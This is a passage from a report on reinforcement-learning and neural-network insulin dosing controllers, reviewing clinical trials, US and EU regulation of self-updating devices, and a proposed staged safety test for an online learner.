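The trial treated 16 inpatients for up to five days. The policy recommended injected doses, and the doctor in charge confirmed them twice a day. Doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations. Between the first and last 24 hours, average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below range barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and nobody had a severe low.

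The trial had no control group, so these results don't show that the policy was better than a doctor. The patients also ate standard hospital meals and had no scheduled exercise. Wang and colleagues planned the trial assuming that ordinary dose adjustment by clinicians would lower glucose by about 45 mg/dL, and it fell by about that much under the policy. Doctors rejected about a tenth of the policy's recommendations, so the low rate of hypoglycemia is a result of the policy and the doctors together.

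Rodrigues and colleagues later made the missing comparison in a randomized trial of a different hospital advisor, which uses machine learning. Patients with type 2 diabetes spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the advisor and 73.6% when senior endocrinologists adjusted their insulin. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the advisor was not meaningfully worse over five days.

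Doctors in that trial adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. This could mean that the advice was excellent or that the doctors had stopped checking it closely. Researchers could find out by slipping deliberately wrong recommendations into a practice exercise with no real patients and counting how many the doctors catch.

### A neural network that copies MPC

Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a pilot trial in which a neural network came within 1.4 percentage points of MPC's time in range. Rodrigues and colleagues put the adjusted difference at 0.63 points.

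Fifteen adults took part, according to the School of Medicine at the University of Virginia, which developed both controllers. Each used the network in one 20-hour hotel session and MPC in another, in random order.

This trial tested a learned controller, but not online reinforcement learning. The network learned from about 4.5 million simulated days of MPC doses to reproduce the dose MPC would have given for each input. It had no reward to maximize and did not experiment with doses, and the researchers fixed its behavior before anyone wore it. When both algorithms ran on identical data, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, enough to change virtual adult 1's glucose by about 1 mg/dL.

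The trial therefore supports the narrower claim that, over 20 hours in a hotel, a neural network can run a pump about as well as the algorithm it copies. This is still useful for reinforcement learning, because such a copy could be a learner's starting policy.

Rodrigues and colleagues also describe a pilot in which six adults used a far smaller network, part of a system called AIDANET, at home for a week. The network needs about 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with 3,500 for the earlier version. Without meal announcements, participants spent 67.7% of the time in range and 1.6% below it. Six people are too few to compare these results with their usual treatment, but the pilot did test a neural-network controller in daily life instead of in the hotel.

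### Reinforcement learning through a pump

AIDANET is also the platform for what appears to be the first test of reinforcement learning in a pump for type 1 diabetes. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a feature called BPS_RL, which adds automatic boluses so that users don't have to announce meals. The FDA allowed the trial based partly on computer simulations.

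The plan was for 16 adults to use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week, spend 18 supervised hours on each version in random order, and then use the new version at home for a week with remote monitoring. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, requires each participant to have a companion who knows how to handle severe hypoglycemia and lives with them or within about 30 minutes.

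The registry entry calls the feature "Reinforcement Learning trained", which suggests the learning took place before use. Neither account specifies whether the policy also updates while a person is using it. The search up to December 6, 2026 found no results from the trial, so the trial isn't yet evidence of benefit or safety.

The university had approached this step gradually. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists an earlier hotel study, *Evaluation of The Postprandial Impact of Automated Priming Bolus*, as completed. It compared a fully automated controller with and without priming boluses, and its description does not mention reinforcement learning. Testing the boluses first makes sense because, if patients have low blood sugar in the later trial, researchers will have some idea whether the automatic boluses or the learned policy caused it. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI)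 Bolus Priming* describes a further study that lasts about nine weeks, mostly at home.

### An online learner that gives advice

The Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor (ABBA), described in *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, is the closest that human testing has come to online reinforcement learning. It recommends doses for people who inject insulin instead of wearing a pump. For the first two weeks, the patient follows a standard dose calculator while a sensor collects data. ABBA uses these data to set its starting parameters, then learns from the results of its own advice. It updates the basal dose once a day. After each meal, it updates the carbohydrate ratio for that meal and a multiplier that scales the whole bolus.

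In a 90-day simulation of 101 adults with type 1 diabetes, ABBA kept glucose in range 80.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the standard calculator. Time below range was 0.9% with ABBA and 4.4% with the calculator. In the first four weeks, when online learning is usually most dangerous, time below range was already 3.5 percentage points lower with ABBA than with the calculator.

The comparison was easier than it would be in a clinic. The virtual patients' insulin sensitivity dropped by half every morning, yet the standard calculator kept its initial settings for all 90 days. A clinician would probably have noticed the high glucose after breakfast and changed the breakfast ratio. The virtual patients also followed every recommendation, and none of them exercised.

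ABBA's safety limits keep each setting between half and twice a starting value chosen by the clinician, but changes to two of the settings multiply. Suppose virtual adult 1 eats 60 g of carbohydrate with glucose at target and no active insulin, which normally calls for 6.05 units. Halving the carbohydrate ratio doubles the dose to 12.1 units, and doubling the bolus multiplier, if it started at 1, doubles it again to 24.2. The adult would need another 180 g of carbohydrate to offset the excess. Both settings would have to go badly wrong at once, and a person might well refuse to inject such a dose, but a pump would deliver it unless another limit prevented it.

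The Swiss group that develops ABBA has since completed a first feasibility study in adults with type 1 diabetes, according to ARTORG Center's *AI for personalized diabetes management*, but the page gives no results. EURICE's *Personalising Diabetes Care in Europe and Beyond* announces the launch of a much larger trial, MELISSA, with about 500 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes in Denmark, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. For 22 weeks, participants use an app that combines ABBA with software that estimates the content of meals. The trial aims to show that ABBA is better than standard care, so it could provide the first substantial evidence on online reinforcement learning for insulin in people.

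Earlier advisors show how much such a trial depends on whether people follow the advice. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a bolus calculator, ABC4D, that adapts its doses using similar past meals. Over 12 weeks it did no better than an ordinary calculator, and participants accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. They may have been right to distrust some of the doses or may have rejected good advice. A trial can distinguish these explanations only if it records both the recommended and injected doses.

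However, adapting doses can help. In a trial reported by Healio (2024), adults with type 1 diabetes used an app that recommended weekly changes to their injected insulin doses. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over two to three months, fell more than that of users who received no weekly recommendations.

Algorithms have also adapted pump settings to individual users, though in a more limited way. HealthDay (2017) describes a 12-week trial in 30 adults in which an algorithm adjusted basal settings every week and carbohydrate ratios every four weeks, with clinicians and patients reviewing the changes. HbA1c fell, but the trial had no control group. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) tested weekly adaptation against a sensor-equipped pump without automated control and concluded that the adaptation needed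 more refinement. The comparison can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of automation because it had no automated group with fixed settings.

Breakthrough T1D, a charity that funds diabetes research, describes pump software called ABX that continuously adapts to each person and gives mealtime insulin without users having to announce their meals. The developers plan a trial in teenagers and young adults. It is unclear from the description whether ABX uses reinforcement learning.

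### What the rules would require of a policy that changes

A trial needs permission to test one device in a limited group, which in the United States is usually an investigational device exemption from the FDA. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, researchers tested their dosing systems in simulation and checked their machine-learning meal detector on records of more than 115,000 meals from 150 people. They then ran a crossover trial under an exemption. A trial of an online learner could follow the same steps, provided its protocol specified how the policy may change.

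Selling a self-updating controller would be harder. Many dosing algorithms reach the US market as "interoperable automated glycemic controllers", a device class with its own requirements, called special controls. Manufacturers must provide clinical data from the people and situations the device is meant for, and the FDA can also require them to monitor rare harms after launch. But once a controller has updated itself while treating a patient, the trial data may no longer describe the version dosing that patient.

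Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. Under FDA guidance from 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from patient to patient, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that learns while treating one person.

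Such a plan would be easier to write for a controller that can change only two or three bounded settings, because a manufacturer could test the extreme combinations in advance. The ABBA example shows why testing each setting separately isn't enough. Nobody can test the extreme combinations of a network's 150,000 weights, so the plan would probably have to specify an automatic test that every new version must pass before the pump uses it, such as thousands of simulated days on virtual patients fitted to the wearer. If a version failed, the pump would keep the old one.

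Such a plan would depend heavily on the simulator. In its 2023 guidance on computer models, the FDA calls for stronger evidence when a decision depends more on the model and when a wrong decision could cause more harm. Both the dependence and the potential harm are high when an automatic test determines whether a new dosing policy is put into use. The UVA/Padova model would be hard to validate to that standard for severe hypoglycemia, where almost no human data support it.

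The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class. Manufacturers need an independent assessor, called a notified body, to approve the device and any later change that could affect its safety. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, this excludes changes the manufacturer specified in the original assessment. In both the EU and the US, then, a manufacturer would have to define in advance how far the policy can change. That requirement suits a controller that adjusts a few settings much better than one that can learn any dosing rule.

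### A staged test for an online learner

An online learner could gain control in four stages. The second column of this table describes what researchers have already done. The order of the stages and all starting and stopping rules are proposals, inferred from clinical targets and the failures seen in simulation.

| Stage | Precedent | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside an approved controller | The neural-network trial ran both algorithms on the same data | The policy has passed simulated tests with exercise, skipped meals and faulty devices | A proposed dose would have taken glucose below 54 mg/dL |
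| Advice only | The Shanghai trial and ABBA | Four weeks of silent running have produced no such dose | Time below 70 mg/dL exceeds 4% over two weeks, or the advice contributes to a severe low |
| Supervised control of a pump | Hotel sessions of 18 to 20 hours | Time below 70 mg/dL was no higher with the advice than with usual treatment | Glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, or staff have to override a dose |
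| Limited home use | A week at home with remote monitoring and a trained companion | Supervised sessions with large meals, exercise and sleep needed no override | Time below 54 mg/dL exceeds 1% over a week, or anyone has a severe low |

Stopping at any stage would return the patient to the approved controller or usual treatment and reset any accumulated error sum. A severe low during home use should pause the trial for everyone until investigators know the cause, because other participants' policies may share the fault.

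Silent running exposes nobody to the learner's doses, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose the learner proposes a 1-unit correction and the approved controller doesn't give it. Five minutes later, glucose is still high and no extra insulin is active, so the learner proposes the unit again. After an hour it has proposed 12 units, although it might have given only one if it had been controlling the pump. Adding up the proposals would make a sensible policy look dangerous. A fairer check takes each proposed dose separately, adds it to the insulin already active and estimates the lowest glucose that would follow.

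Silent running can't reveal mistakes that develop only when the learner's own doses determine what happens next, so a clean record should lead to more supervision before home use.

Advice works only for decisions that people have time to consider. A pump that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and nobody could approve them all. This stage can therefore test meal boluses and daily changes to settings, but the five-minute doses have to be tested later, in supervised sessions.

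The supervised stage should begin with learning switched off, so that staff can check the policy before it changes. Even with learning switched on, a session of 18 or 20 hours is too short to show what the policy will become. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune theirs for 30 days, and after a month of this at home, a patient could be using a policy that nobody had supervised.

One remedy is to separate learning from dosing. At home, the pump would run a fixed version of the algorithm while a copy learned from the incoming data without controlling doses. The copy would take over only after passing the simulated tests, and a large change would send the patient back for another supervised session. Adapting weekly or monthly would probably sacrifice little benefit, since even the daily updates that Kashani and colleagues simulated took weeks to have much effect.

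Home trials also have to be much larger than the first ones. Sixteen people at home for a week provide 112 days of experience. If none of them had a severe low, the true rate could still be as high as about ten per person per year, by the rule of three. If half of MELISSA's 500 participants used ABBA for 22 weeks without a severe low, that upper limit would fall to about one in 35 years of use. But this result would apply to advice that a person can refuse, so a pump would need its own trial of that size.

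The choice of participants also limits the evidence. The Virginia trial excludes anyone who has had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year. That is sensible for a first test, but these patients are among those who could gain the most from a safer controller. They would need a separate trial, with closer supervision at night, before anyone offered them a pump that learns.
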